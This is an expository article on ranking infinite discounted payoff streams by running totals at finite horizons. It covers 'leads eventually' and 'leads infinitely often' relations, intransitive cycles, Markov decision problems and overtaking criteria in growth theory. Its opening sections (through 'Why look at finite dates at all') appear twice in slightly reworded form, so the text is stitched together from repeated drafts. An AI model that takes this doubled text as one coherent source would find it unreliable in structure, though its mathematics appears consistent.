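# Intransitive preferences from comparing discounted payoffs over infinitely many horizons

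## Payoff streams, horizons and preference relations

Decision theory and dynamic optimization often compare plans with no end date, such as a rule for harvesting a forest or a maintenance schedule for a bridge. Each plan yields a payoff in every period, forever. The usual method is to give later payoffs less weight and add them all up, which gives one number per plan. But two plans can have the same total, and then which plan is ahead in the running totals may change repeatedly as more periods are counted.

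A steady plan pays 3 in every period. An alternating plan pays 2 in the first period, then 6, 0, 6, 0 and so on without end. If a payoff counts half as much with each period of delay, both plans are worth 6 in total. Their running totals over the first six periods are as follows.

| Date | Steady plan | Alternating plan | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | steady |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5 | alternating |
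| 3 | 5.25 | 5 | steady |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.75 | alternating |
| 5 | 5.8125 | 5.75 | steady |
| 6 | 5.90625 | 5.9375 | alternating |

The gap halves every period, never closes, and changes sign each time.

One rule calls a plan better than a rival if it is ahead at infinitely many dates. Méder, Flesch and Peeters laid the groundwork for such comparisons in *Optimal choice for finite and infinite horizons* (2012), which separated two senses in which long horizons can favour one strategy over another and examined the resulting relations. Under the infinitely-many-dates rule, several plans can form a cycle, each better than the next and the last better than the first, even with standard textbook discounting. This requires all the plans in the cycle to have exactly the same total value. Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan proved in *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems* (2017)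 that, at least in deterministic problems with finitely many states, there is always a plan that no rival permanently overtakes, so an agent still has something to choose. Whether an agent with cyclic preferences loses anything by trading on them depends on the trades it is offered. Other rules rank the same plans without cycles.

### Discounting and running totals

A payoff stream is the infinite sequence of payoffs x₁, x₂, x₃, … that a plan produces, one per period. The numbers can stand for money or for "utils", units that measure how much the agent values an outcome.

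Exponential discounting fixes a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the payoff in period t by δ^(t−1). At δ = ½ a payoff of 1 counts as 1 in the first period, ½ in the second and ¼ in the third. A horizon T is a finite date at which somebody adds up the payoffs so far, and the running total at that date is

V_T = x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + … + δ^(T−1)x_T.

For a stream of 1 per period at δ = ½, the running totals are 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on. They approach 2, which is the stream's full discounted value. This limit exists for every stream with bounded payoffs, because the discounted sizes of payoffs no larger than M in size add up to at most M/(1−δ).

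The continuation value w_t = x_t + δx_(t+1) + δ²x_(t+2) + … is the value of all payoffs from period t on, discounted to period t. With δ = 1/2, a stream that pays 1 every period has w_t = 2 for every t, because the remaining payoffs are always the same. A stream that pays 0 in period 1 and 2 in every later period has w₁ = 2 but w₂ = 4.

Running totals and continuation values fit together in one identity:

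full discounted value = V_T + δ^T · w_(T+1).

With 1 per period and T = 3, the identity gives 1¾ + ⅛ · 2 = 2. It explains the table above. If two streams have the same full discounted value, the one that leads at T must have the smaller continuation value after T. The steady plan's continuation value is always 6. The alternating plan's continuation value is 8 just before a payoff of 6, so the plan is behind at that moment, and 4 just before a payoff of 0, so it is ahead.

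Exponential discounting is a special case of the discounting studied in *Decreasing Impatience* (2021), which gives period t a general weight f(t) and assumes that the ratio f(t+1)/f(t) never falls as t grows. Hyperbolic discounters, whose ratio rises, can prefer 10 today to 15 tomorrow but 15 in 31 days to 10 in 30. An exponential discounter cannot, because the ratio is always δ and a delay therefore multiplies both discounted values by the same factor. At δ = ½, for example, the first choice is between values of 10 and 7.5, and a thirty-day delay divides both by 2³⁰. Such reversals are the usual explanation when preferences over time look incoherent, but exponential discounting rules them out, so a preference cycle that occurs under it must have another source.

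### What a preference relation can fail to be

A preference relation describes how an agent compares options in pairs, using the basic relation "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers X to Y if X is at least as good as Y but Y is not at least as good as X, and it is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. The strict preferences form the strict part of the relation. Five properties of preference relations matter for endless plans.

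A relation is complete if, for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Many real preferences are incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. She does not rank the two losses, not even as equally bad.

A relation is asymmetric if, whenever X stands in it to Y, Y does not stand in it to X. Strict preference is asymmetric by definition, but many ordinary comparisons are not. For example, two tennis players can each have beaten the other. "Ahead at infinitely many dates" is not asymmetric either, since the steady and alternating plans are each ahead of the other at infinitely many dates, so it cannot serve as a strict preference without some modification.

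Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The best-known failure involves 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the cup before. Nobody can taste one grain, so a drinker who dislikes sugar is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

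Her strict preferences, however, are transitive, because if she can taste that one cup is less sweet than a second, and the second less sweet than a third, she can taste that the first is less sweet than the third. A relation whose strict part is transitive is called quasi-transitive. A tenant choosing among three flats can violate even this condition. One flat is ten minutes from work at a rent of 1,200, one is twenty minutes away at 1,050, and one is thirty minutes away at 900. If two rents differ by less than 200, she prefers the shorter commute, and if they differ by more, she has no preference. She therefore strictly prefers the near flat to the middle one and the middle one to the far one, but has no preference between the near and far flats.

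The tenant's preferences are at least acyclic, meaning that no chain of strict preferences leads from an option back to itself. Violations of this property are the easiest to see. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Schumm (1987), someone chooses between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison she finds the other two colours equally attractive, so all three preferences are strict and they form a cycle.

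Of the last three properties, transitivity implies quasi-transitivity, and quasi-transitivity implies acyclicity, but neither converse holds in general (Bossert and Suzumura, 2005, *Rational Choice on Arbitrary Domains*). The coffee drinker and the tenant are the counterexamples. Bossert and Suzumura also recall a result of Amartya Sen's that explains why acyclicity gets so much attention: a relation is acyclic if and only if every finite menu contains at least one option to which the agent strictly prefers nothing else on the menu. The tenant's preferences meet this condition, but the ornament lover's do not, because for each of the three boxes there is another that the ornament lover strictly prefers.

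### Trees, states and strategies

Plans usually come from a sequence of choices, and a decision tree is the simplest way to represent that sequence. At each node the agent chooses an action, and each action is a branch that has a payoff and leads to the next node. If a plan has no last period, the tree is infinite. A strategy specifies an action for every node the agent could reach. If there are no chance events, following a strategy produces a single path through the tree, and the payoffs along that path are the strategy's payoff stream.

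An infinite tree can have any payoffs on its branches, but a finite Markov decision problem is more restricted. Flesch and colleagues define it as having a finite set of states, a finite set of actions in each state, and, for each action in each state, a payoff and a probability distribution over the next state. The problem is deterministic if each action leads to a single next state with certainty. A history lists the states and actions up to the present, and a pure strategy (one without randomization) assigns an action to each history. Drawing one node for each history turns the problem into a tree.

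The plans in the table need only four states. From the starting state, one action yields 3 and leads to a state that yields 3 in every later period. The other action yields 2 and leads into a loop of two states, one yielding 6 and the other 0. The only real choice is in the first period, so there are two possible payoff streams.

In a deterministic problem, each pure strategy yields exactly one stream, so ranking strategies is equivalent to ranking streams. Computer scientists often represent the deterministic case using graphs. *Graph Planning with Expected Finite Horizon* describes the classical planning problem as a directed graph with weighted edges, and a plan as an infinite path through it. A strategy is stationary if its action depends only on the current state. If there are finitely many states, the path must revisit one of them, after which a stationary strategy repeats the same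 actions and its payoffs cycle. If a strategy depends on the whole history, its payoffs need not become periodic.

If transitions are random, a strategy gives a probability distribution over streams, and Flesch and colleagues compare expected payoffs period by period. Each strategy again has one sequence of numbers, but averaging can produce sequences that no deterministic problem of the same size would contain.

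### Why look at finite dates at all

Running totals are useful because, without discounting, many streams have no total that can be used to compare them. A stream of 1 per period and a stream of 2 per period both add up to infinity, although the stream of 2s is ahead at every date. The stream 1, −1, 1, −1, … has running totals 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which have no limit. Economists and operations researchers often compare long-run average payoffs instead, but the average ignores any difference in running totals that stays bounded. For example, a stream that pays 0 in the first period and 1 in every later period has the same long-run average as a stream that always pays 1, although its running total is one unit lower at every date.

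Discounting removes the infinite totals, but payoff streams can still tie. The first example in Flesch and colleagues shows how much tied streams can differ. There are two states, x and y, and the agent starts in x. In x it can stay for a payoff of 1 or move to y for a payoff of 0. In y its only action pays 2 and keeps it there. The discount factor is ½.

An agent that always stays gets 1 forever, with discounted running totals 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅞, …. An agent that moves at once gets 0 and then 2 forever, with running totals 0, 1, 1½, 1¾, …. Both streams have a full discounted value of 2. (The published example has 1 for both because it normalises payoffs, which doesn't change which stream leads.) But the mover's running total is always the stayer's from one period earlier, so the mover is behind at every horizon, by 1, then ½, then ¼, and so on. An agent that stays for a while and then moves in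 period n has the same running total as the stayer until period n−1 and a lower one from period n on. Every strategy is therefore optimal by full discounted value, but always staying is eventually ahead of all the others.

This matters only when two streams have the same full discounted value. If one has a higher value, its running total eventually pulls ahead and stays ahead, because the two totals converge to different limits. In the example, the streams tie only when δ is exactly ½. At δ = 0.51, moving at once is worth about 2.08 and staying about 2.04, so the stayer leads early but the mover leads from some date on.

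The case for caring about a vanishing gap is that endless plans tend to get cut short. If the plan might stop at some unknown date and the agent values what it has collected by then at V_T, the stayer does better whatever the date is. Someone who thinks only full discounted value matters will count the streams as equally good and say that the lead appears only because one stops counting at a finite date. I think the argument from early stopping is good in this example, but it depends on what δ stands for.

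## Payoff streams, horizons and preference relations

Problems in decision theory and dynamic optimization often involve comparing plans with no end date, such as a rule for harvesting a forest or a maintenance schedule for a bridge. Each plan yields a payoff in every period. The usual way to compare two plans is to give later payoffs less weight and add them all up, which gives one total per plan. But two plans can have exactly the same total, and if these weighted payoffs are added only up to a finite date, the plan that is ahead may change again and again as that date moves later.

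A steady plan pays 3 in every period, and an alternating plan pays 2 in the first period and then 6, 0, 6, 0 and so on forever. If a payoff counts half as much for each period it is delayed, both plans are worth 6 in total. Their running totals at the first six dates are as follows.

| Date | Steady plan | Alternating plan | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | steady |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5 | alternating |
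| 3 | 5.25 | 5 | steady |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.75 | alternating |
| 5 | 5.8125 | 5.75 | steady |
| 6 | 5.90625 | 5.9375 | alternating |

The gap halves every period, never closes, and changes sign each time.

One rule for comparing plans calls a plan better than a rival if it is ahead at infinitely many dates. Méder, Flesch and Peeters laid the groundwork for such comparisons in *Optimal choice for finite and infinite horizons* (2012), where they separated two senses in which long horizons can favour one strategy over another and examined the resulting relations. Even with standard textbook discounting, several plans can form a circle under this rule, each better than the next and the last better than the first. This can happen only if all the plans in the circle have exactly the same total value. In *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems* (2017), Flesch, Predtetchinski and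 Solan proved that a deterministic problem with finitely many states always has a plan such that no rival is ahead of it at every date from some point on. Whether an agent with circular preferences loses anything by trading on them depends on the trades it is offered, and other rules rank the same plans without any circle.

### Discounting and running totals

A payoff stream is the infinite sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … of payoffs that a plan produces, one per period. The payoffs can be amounts of money or "utils", units that measure how much the agent values an outcome.

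Exponential discounting fixes a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the payoff in period t by δ^(t−1). At δ = ½ a payoff of 1 counts as 1 in the first period, ½ in the second and ¼ in the third. A horizon T is a finite date at which somebody adds up the payoffs so far, and the running total at that date is

V_T = x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + … + δ^(T−1)x_T.

For a stream of 1 per period at δ = ½, the running discounted totals are 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on. They approach a limit of 2, which is the stream's full discounted value. Such a limit exists for every stream with bounded payoffs, because if no payoff is larger than M in size, the sizes of the discounted payoffs add up to at most M/(1−δ).

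The continuation value w_t is the value of all payoffs from period t on, discounted to period t: w_t = x_t + δx_(t+1) + δ²x_(t+2) + …. With δ = 1/2, a stream that pays 1 every period has w_t = 2 for every t, because the remaining payoffs are always the same. A stream that pays 0 in the first period and 2 in every later period has w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 4.

Running totals and continuation values fit together in one identity:

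full discounted value = V_T + δ^T · w_(T+1).

With 1 per period and T = 3, the identity gives 1¾ + ⅛ · 2 = 2. It also explains the table above. If two streams have the same full discounted value, the one that leads at T must have the smaller continuation value after T. The steady plan's continuation value is always 6. The alternating plan's is 8 just before a payoff of 6, so it is behind then, and 4 just before a payoff of 0, so it is ahead.

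Exponential discounting is one member of a larger family. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) uses a general weight f(t) on period t and focuses on agents whose ratio f(t+1)/f(t) never falls as t grows. Hyperbolic discounters, whose ratio rises, can prefer 10 today to 15 tomorrow and yet prefer 15 in 31 days to 10 in 30. An exponential discounter cannot, because the ratio is always δ and delaying both payoffs equally shrinks their values by the same factor. At δ = ½, the choice is between 10 and 7.5, and a thirty-day delay divides both by 2^30. Reversals like the hyperbolic one are the usual explanation when preferences over time look incoherent, but a preference cycle that occurs under exponential discounting must have some other source.

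### What a preference relation can fail to be

A preference relation describes how an agent compares pairs of options, using "at least as good as" as the basic relation. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if X is at least as good as Y but Y is not at least as good as X, and is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other. The strict part of the relation consists of only the strict preferences.

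A preference relation is complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Many real preferences are incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. She has no ranking of the two losses, which is different from being indifferent between them.

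A relation is asymmetric if, whenever X stands in it to Y, Y does not stand in it to X. Strict preference is asymmetric by definition, but many ordinary comparisons are not. For example, two tennis players can each have beaten the other. "Ahead at infinitely many dates" is not asymmetric either, because the steady and the alternating plan are each ahead of the other at infinitely many dates, so it must be modified before it can serve as a strict preference.

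Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The best-known failure involves 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the cup before it. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker who dislikes sugar is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

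Her strict preferences, however, are transitive. If she can taste that a cup with 300 grains is sweeter than one with none, and that 600 grains is sweeter than 300, she can also tell 600 from none. A relation whose strict part is transitive is called quasi-transitive. Some preferences fail even this condition, such as those of a tenant comparing three flats. The first is ten minutes from work at a rent of 1,200, the second is twenty minutes away at 1,050, and the third is thirty minutes away at 900. If two rents differ by less than 200, she prefers the shorter commute, and if they differ by more, she has no preference. She therefore strictly prefers the first flat to the second and the second to the third, but has no preference between the first and the third.

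The tenant's preferences are at least acyclic, meaning that no chain of strict preferences leads from an option back to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of cyclic preferences, taken from Schumm (1987), in which someone chooses between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison she finds the two boxes equally attractive in the other colours.

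Every transitive relation is quasi-transitive and every quasi-transitive relation is acyclic, but neither converse holds in general (the coffee drinker and the tenant are counterexamples). *Rational Choice on Arbitrary Domains* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2005) sets out these implications and recalls a result of Amartya Sen's that explains why acyclicity gets so much attention. A preference relation is acyclic if and only if every finite menu contains at least one option to which the agent strictly prefers nothing else on the menu. The tenant can therefore always pick a flat to which no other is strictly preferred, while the ornament lover will prefer another box whichever one she picks.

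### Trees, states and strategies

Plans usually come from a sequence of choices, which a decision tree can represent. Each node is a moment of choice, and each branch is an action, with its payoff, that leads to the next node. If a plan has no last period, the tree is infinite. A strategy specifies an action at every node the agent could reach. If chance plays no part, a strategy determines one path through the tree, and the payoffs along that path are the strategy's payoff stream.

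An infinite tree can have any payoffs on its branches, but a finite Markov decision problem is more restricted. Flesch and colleagues define it as having a finite set of states and, in each state, a finite set of actions. Each action in each state has a payoff and a probability distribution over the next state. The problem is deterministic if each action leads to a single state with certainty. A history lists the states and actions up to the present, and a pure strategy (one without randomization) assigns an action to each history. Drawing one node for each history turns the problem into a tree.

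The plans in the table need only four states. From the starting state, one action pays 3 and leads to a state that pays 3 forever. The other action pays 2 and leads to a loop of two states, one paying 6 and the other 0. The only real choice is in the first period, and it determines which of two payoff streams follows.

In a deterministic problem, each pure strategy yields exactly one stream, so ranking strategies is equivalent to ranking streams. Computer scientists often describe the deterministic case using graphs. In *Graph Planning with Expected Finite Horizon*, the problem is a directed graph with a weight on every edge, and a plan is an infinite path through it. A strategy is stationary if its action depends only on the current state. With finitely many states, some state on the path must repeat, and a stationary strategy then repeats the same sequence of actions, so its payoffs are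 eventually periodic. If a strategy depends on the whole history, its payoffs may never become periodic.

If transitions are random, a strategy gives a probability distribution over streams. Flesch and colleagues compare expected payoffs, so each strategy still has one sequence of numbers. But that sequence can be something like ½, ¼, ⅛, …, which no finite deterministic problem could produce, because its payoffs all come from a finite list.

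### Why look at finite dates at all

Running totals are needed because many undiscounted payoff streams have no finite total. A stream of 1 per period and a stream of 2 per period both add up to infinity, although the stream of 2s is ahead at every date. The stream 1, −1, 1, −1, … has running totals 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which have no limit. The long-run average payoff is a common substitute, but it ignores any difference in running totals that stays bounded. A stream that pays 0 in the first period and 1 in every later period has the same average as a stream that always pays 1, although its running total is always one unit lower.

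Discounting makes total payoffs finite, but different payoff streams can still have the same total. The first example in Flesch and colleagues shows how different such streams can be. There are two states, x and y, and the agent starts in x. In x it can stay, which pays 1, or move to y, which pays 0. In y its only action is to stay, which pays 2. The discount factor is ½.

An agent that always stays gets 1 forever, with discounted running totals 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅞, …. An agent that moves at once gets 0 and then 2 forever, with running totals 0, 1, 1½, 1¾, …. Both streams have a full discounted value of 2. (The published figure is 1 for both because payoffs are normalised, which does not change who leads.) But the mover's running total is always the stayer's from one period earlier, so the mover is behind at every horizon, first by 1, then by ½, then by ¼, and so on. An agent that stays for a while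 and moves in period n is level with the stayer through period n−1 and behind from period n on. Every strategy in the problem is therefore optimal by full discounted value, but always staying eventually leads all the others.

Finite dates matter in this way only when two streams have the same full discounted value. If one stream has a higher value, its running total is larger from some date on, because the two totals converge to different limits. In the example, the streams tie only when δ is exactly ½. At δ = 0.51, moving at once is worth about 2.08 and staying about 2.04, so moving at once has the larger running total from some date on.

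Someone who thinks only full discounted value matters will regard the streams as equally good, and the vanishing gap between them as merely an effect of the date at which one compares them. The reason to care about the gap is that supposedly endless plans tend to stop. If the stopping date is unknown and the agent values what it has collected by then at V_T, the stayer does better whatever the date turns out to be.

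That argument is good when δ measures impatience, but much weaker when δ is the chance that the plan survives another period. In that case, the full discounted value is the expected sum of the undiscounted payoffs, so it already averages over all the stopping dates. If the plan stops at T, the agent holds the undiscounted sum rather than V_T. This sum is T for the stayer and 2(T−1) for the mover, so the mover is ahead from the third period on.

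One plan can be better than another because it is faster, even when no payoffs accumulate. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons* (2019), by Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, concerns an agent that wants to reach a target state. Two strategies may have the same, highest possible probability of eventually reaching it, while at every sufficiently late date one is more likely than the other to have reached it already. The paper shows that some strategies that maximize the probability of eventually reaching the target still lose this comparison.

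Maximising the total payoff up to one distant date T would be simpler, but this criterion can favour plans that postpone losses until after T. In another two-state example from Flesch and colleagues, with δ between ½ and 1, the agent can stay put for 0 per period, or take a payoff of 1 once and then suffer −3 in every later period. For any fixed T, the best plan is to wait until period T and take the 1, because the losses then come after T and are not counted. The best plan therefore changes whenever T does. *Percolation Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the same problem in a different model, where no strategy is optimal for every fixed horizon, even if only long horizons are considered, and the analysis uses discounting instead.

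The remaining possibility is to compare two plans at all long horizons together. This settles the stay-or-move example, because the stayer leads at every long horizon. The steady and alternating plans each lead at infinitely many horizons, so any ranking of them depends on how one treats those leads.

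## What it means to win on infinitely many horizons

When the lead between two plans keeps changing, "ahead in the long run" can mean ahead at every date after some point, or only at infinitely many dates. Either definition may or may not count dates at which the running totals are equal. This gives four relations, and only the two that require only infinitely many dates, rather than every date after some point, can rank plans in a cycle.

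### Four ways to be ahead

V_T(X) stands for the running total of option X at horizon T.

| Relation | Condition |
|---|---|
| X leads Y eventually | There is a date N such that V_T(X) > V_T(Y) at every horizon T ≥ N |
| X is at least level with Y eventually | There is a date N such that V_T(X) ≥ V_T(Y) at every horizon T ≥ N |
| X leads Y infinitely often | For every date N there is a horizon T ≥ N at which V_T(X) > V_T(Y) |
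| X is at least level with Y infinitely often | For every date N there is a horizon T ≥ N at which V_T(X) ≥ V_T(Y) |

Only the order of the running totals matters here, so the definitions work with or without discounting. They also work for other quantities that depend on the horizon, such as the probability of having reached a target by date T. An example in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons* has an agent that makes repeated attempts to reach a target and can choose a success probability of 0, ½ or ⅞ each time. A constant strategy always chooses ½, and a bunched strategy repeats the pattern 0, ⅞, 0. After one attempt the chances of having reached the target are ½ for the constant strategy and 0 for the bunched one. After two attempts they are ¾ and ⅞, and after three they are both ⅞. The same pattern then starts again on the remaining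 ⅛ chance of failure. (The paper prints the shared probability after 3k attempts as (7/8)^k, but it should be 1 − (1/8)^k.)

So in every block of three attempts, the constant strategy is ahead once, the bunched strategy is ahead once, and they are level once. Each strategy leads the other infinitely often, and neither stays at least level with the other from some point on.

Leading eventually is the strongest of the four relations and implies the other three. The weakest is being at least level infinitely often, which the other three all imply. The two in between, leading infinitely often and being at least level eventually, do not imply each other. An option is at least level with an exact copy of itself at every date but never leads it. The steady plan leads the alternating plan infinitely often but also falls behind it infinitely often.

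### How the relations deny each other

Suppose X does not lead Y eventually. Then, however late a date one picks, there is a later horizon at which X is not ahead, and at that horizon Y is at least level. So Y is at least level with X infinitely often. The argument also runs backwards, and it works in the same way if one replaces "leads" with "is at least level". This gives two equivalences:

- X leads Y infinitely often if and only if Y is not at least level with X eventually.
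- X is at least level with Y infinitely often if and only if Y does not lead X eventually.

Each "infinitely often" relation is therefore the negation of an "eventually" relation with the options swapped. So Flesch and colleagues can equivalently define an optimal strategy as one that no rival beats at every sufficiently long horizon, or as one that does at least as well as each rival at infinitely many horizons. Those horizons may differ from rival to rival.

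### Which properties hold

A relation is reflexive if every option stands in it to itself. The other properties in the table are those of the previous section.

| Relation | Reflexive | Asymmetric | Complete | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads eventually | no | yes | no | yes |
| At least level eventually | yes | no | no | yes |
| Leads infinitely often | no | no | no | no |
| At least level infinitely often | yes | no | yes | no |

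The "eventually" relations are transitive. If X leads Y at every horizon from date 40 on, and Y leads Z at every horizon from date 70 on, then X leads Z at every horizon from the later date, 70, on. The same argument works with "at least level" in place of "leads". Neither relation is complete, because neither ranks the steady and alternating plans against each other.

The relation "at least level at infinitely many horizons" is complete. At each horizon, at least one of the two options is at least level with the other. Since there are infinitely many horizons, at least one option must be at least level at infinitely many of them.

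Leading infinitely often is not quite a complete relation, because it leaves unranked those pairs of options whose running totals are identical from some date on. These are the only unranked pairs. If neither option leads the other infinitely often, then by the equivalences above each is eventually at least level with the other, so their totals are eventually identical.

The proof of transitivity fails for the "infinitely often" relations because two infinite sets of horizons need not overlap. If X leads Y only at odd horizons and Y leads Z only at even ones, X may never lead Z. The proof still works if one of the two comparisons holds eventually. For example, if X is at least level with Y from horizon 40 on and Y leads Z infinitely often, then X leads Z at every horizon from 40 on where Y leads Z, and there are infinitely many of these.

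### The smallest failure of transitivity

Three options, D, E and F, and two rankings that alternate forever are enough to break transitivity.

| Horizon | Ahead | Middle | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | D | E | F |
| Even | F | D | E |

E leads F at every odd horizon, and F leads D at every even horizon. Transitivity would then require E to lead D infinitely often. But D is ahead of E in both rankings, so E never leads or ties D. Neither "infinitely often" relation is therefore transitive.

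The three options also form a cycle. D leads E at every horizon, E leads F at the odd ones, and F leads D at the even ones. The next section gives discounted payoffs that produce these rankings.

No smaller example would show that "at least level infinitely often" can fail transitivity. A reflexive relation on two options is always transitive. If only one ranking keeps coming back, that ranking holds at every horizon from some date on, so the relation matches it and is transitive too. "Leads infinitely often" does fail with two options, but only on a technicality. The steady and alternating plans each lead the other infinitely often, so transitivity would require the steady plan to lead itself, which is impossible.

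The example generalizes to any finite menu. Such a menu allows only finitely many rankings, even counting ties, so after some date every ranking that appears is one that occurs infinitely often. One can think of each of these recurring rankings as held by one member of a committee. X then leads Y eventually if every member ranks X above Y, and infinitely often if at least one member does.

How often a ranking recurs makes no difference, as long as it recurs infinitely often. Suppose that the ranking F, D, E held only at horizons 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and D, E, F at all others. F would still lead D infinitely often, even though D would be ahead at more than 99.9% of the first million horizons. This is awkward for anyone who defends the rule by saying that a plan might stop at an unknown date, because on almost any reasonable guess about that date, D would probably be ahead.

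### Why every cycle contains mutual wins

In the cycle of D, E and F, D leads E on infinitely many horizons, but E leads D on only finitely many. In the other two pairs, each leads the other on infinitely many horizons. This pattern is not specific to the example.

The one-way part of a relation consists of the pairs in which X stands in the relation to Y but Y does not stand in it to X. The equivalences above show what this comes to for each of the four relations:

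- For "leads eventually", the one-way part is the relation itself, because two options cannot both lead eventually.
- For "at least level infinitely often", the one-way part is again "leads eventually", because Y fails to be at least level with X infinitely often exactly when X leads Y eventually.
- For "at least level eventually", X must be at least level eventually and also lead infinitely often.
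- For "leads infinitely often", the one-way part is the same combination. X must lead infinitely often, and Y must not, which means that X is at least level with Y eventually.

The four relations therefore have only two distinct one-way parts. One is "leads eventually", which we already know is transitive. The other combines being at least level eventually with leading infinitely often. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons* calls this combination "weakly overtakes".

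Weak overtaking is transitive too. Suppose X weakly overtakes Y and Y weakly overtakes Z. From some horizon on, X is at least level with Y and Y is at least level with Z, so X is at least level with Z. X also leads Y at infinitely many horizons. At all but finitely many of these, Y is at least level with Z, so X leads Z.

Transitive one-way wins cannot form a cycle. If X had a one-way win over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, transitivity would give X a one-way win over itself, which is impossible. In fact, a cycle of three or more options needs at least two pairs with mutual wins. Suppose A beats B in the cycle and only that pair has mutual wins. The one-way wins would then lead from B through the rest of the cycle back to A, so transitivity would give B a one-way win over A, contradicting A's win over B. The cycle of D, E and F has exactly two mutual pairs, the minimum.

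Strict preference is asymmetric, so an agent can base strict preferences only on the one-way parts of the "infinitely often" relations, and those parts contain no cycles. Someone who insists that X is better than Y whenever X leads infinitely often must also accept that, in every mutual pair, each option is better than the other. That is hard to make sense of even with only two options.

Other rules for alternating rankings can produce cycles of one-way wins. Suppose that three rankings take turns: D, E, F at one horizon, E, F, D at the next and F, D, E at the one after. Then D leads E, E leads F and F leads D, each at two out of every three horizons. A rule that prefers the option that leads at a majority of horizons would therefore give a cycle of one-way wins, the pattern Condorcet found in majority voting. A rule based on leading infinitely often avoids this because each option in a pair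 leads the other at infinitely many horizons, so the wins go both ways.

The choice between the two one-way parts can also matter. In an example from Flesch and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is for a payoff of 0, or take a payoff of 1, then pay 1 back in the next period and return to the start. Without discounting, taking and repaying forever gives running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, …, while staying gives 0 at every horizon. Taking and repaying weakly overtakes staying but does not lead it eventually, because the two are level at every even horizon. Staying is therefore kept if one drops only options that another option leads eventually, but not if one also drops those that another option weakly overtakes. With any discounting, each repayment counts for less than the payoff before it, so taking and repaying is ahead at every horizon and both tests drop staying.

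### Whether mutual wins are ties

If two options keep overtaking each other, an agent could regard them as equally good or decline to rank them. Roxin's *Partial Order and Optimal Control* (1990) uses the relation "at least level eventually", which leaves such pairs unranked. If neither option is at least level eventually, each is ahead at infinitely many dates, and Roxin concluded that which one is preferable depends on when the process ends.

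Roxin's example is a damped oscillator that starts at rest. The agent can push it in either direction with a force of at most 1 and wants the oscillator's displacement to be as large as possible at the end. If the end date is known, the best plan is to push at full force throughout, reversing direction at regular intervals timed so that the displacement peaks on that date. A plan timed for a different date makes the displacement peak at different moments. The lead keeps switching between two such plans forever, so neither is best at every late date, and Roxin treats each as maximal, meaning that no other plan ranks above it.

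"At least level infinitely often" instead treats mutual wins as ties, which makes the preferences intransitive. On that reading, D ties with F and F ties with E, but D is strictly better than E. The coffee drinker's preferences in the previous section have the same structure. If one leaves D and F unranked, and likewise E and F, the only ranking that remains is D above E, and a single ranking can't violate transitivity.

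Without discounting, it is often hard to defend calling two options tied when each is ahead at infinitely many horizons. If they were equally good, adding any small bonus to one should make it better. Suppose one option has running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, … and the other has a constant running total of ½. Raising the constant total to 0.6 doesn't make that option the winner, since the first is still ahead at odd horizons and behind at even ones. The case for a tie is better with discounting, because two options can keep changing places only if the gap between their totals shrinks towards zero, and a fixed bonus will eventually outweigh that gap.

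### From Ramsey's saving problem to Markov decision problems

Comparisons of this kind began in the study of economic growth. In 1928 Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save if there is no last generation and later generations count as much as earlier ones. Total utility can then be infinite. Ramsey avoided this by adding up how far each period falls short of the highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called bliss.

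In 1965 Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compared growth programmes through their running totals instead, and David Gale developed similar comparisons at about the same time. Schochetman and Smith (2004) credit both with the overtaking criterion in *Optimality Criteria for Deterministic Discrete Time Infinite Horizon Optimization*, and define it using costs, so a lower running total is better. Plan x overtakes plan y if the lower limit of y's running cost minus x's is at least zero. Plan x can therefore have the higher running cost at every horizon, as long as the excess shrinks to zero.

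That allowance makes a large difference under discounting. Schochetman and Smith show that if some plan has a finite total cost, the plans that overtake all others are exactly those with the lowest total. The same holds for what they call weak overtaking, which requires only that the shortfall vanish along some sequence of dates. The steady and alternating plans are equally good by either standard, because the gap between them goes to zero. The cycles studied here depend on exact comparisons, in which any lead counts, however small.

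When plans keep changing places, there may be no plan that overtakes every other. In 1970 William Brock proposed a weaker requirement, weak maximality, under which a plan is optimal if no other attainable plan overtakes it. *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems as the Optimal Solution to the Infinite Horizon Optimization Problems* (2008) applies Brock's idea to growth models but changes what counts as the total at date T. A plain running total penalises a nation that has saved heavily, because it leaves out unused capital. The paper therefore includes what people would consume if a sudden "doomsday" at T led them to use up the remaining stock.

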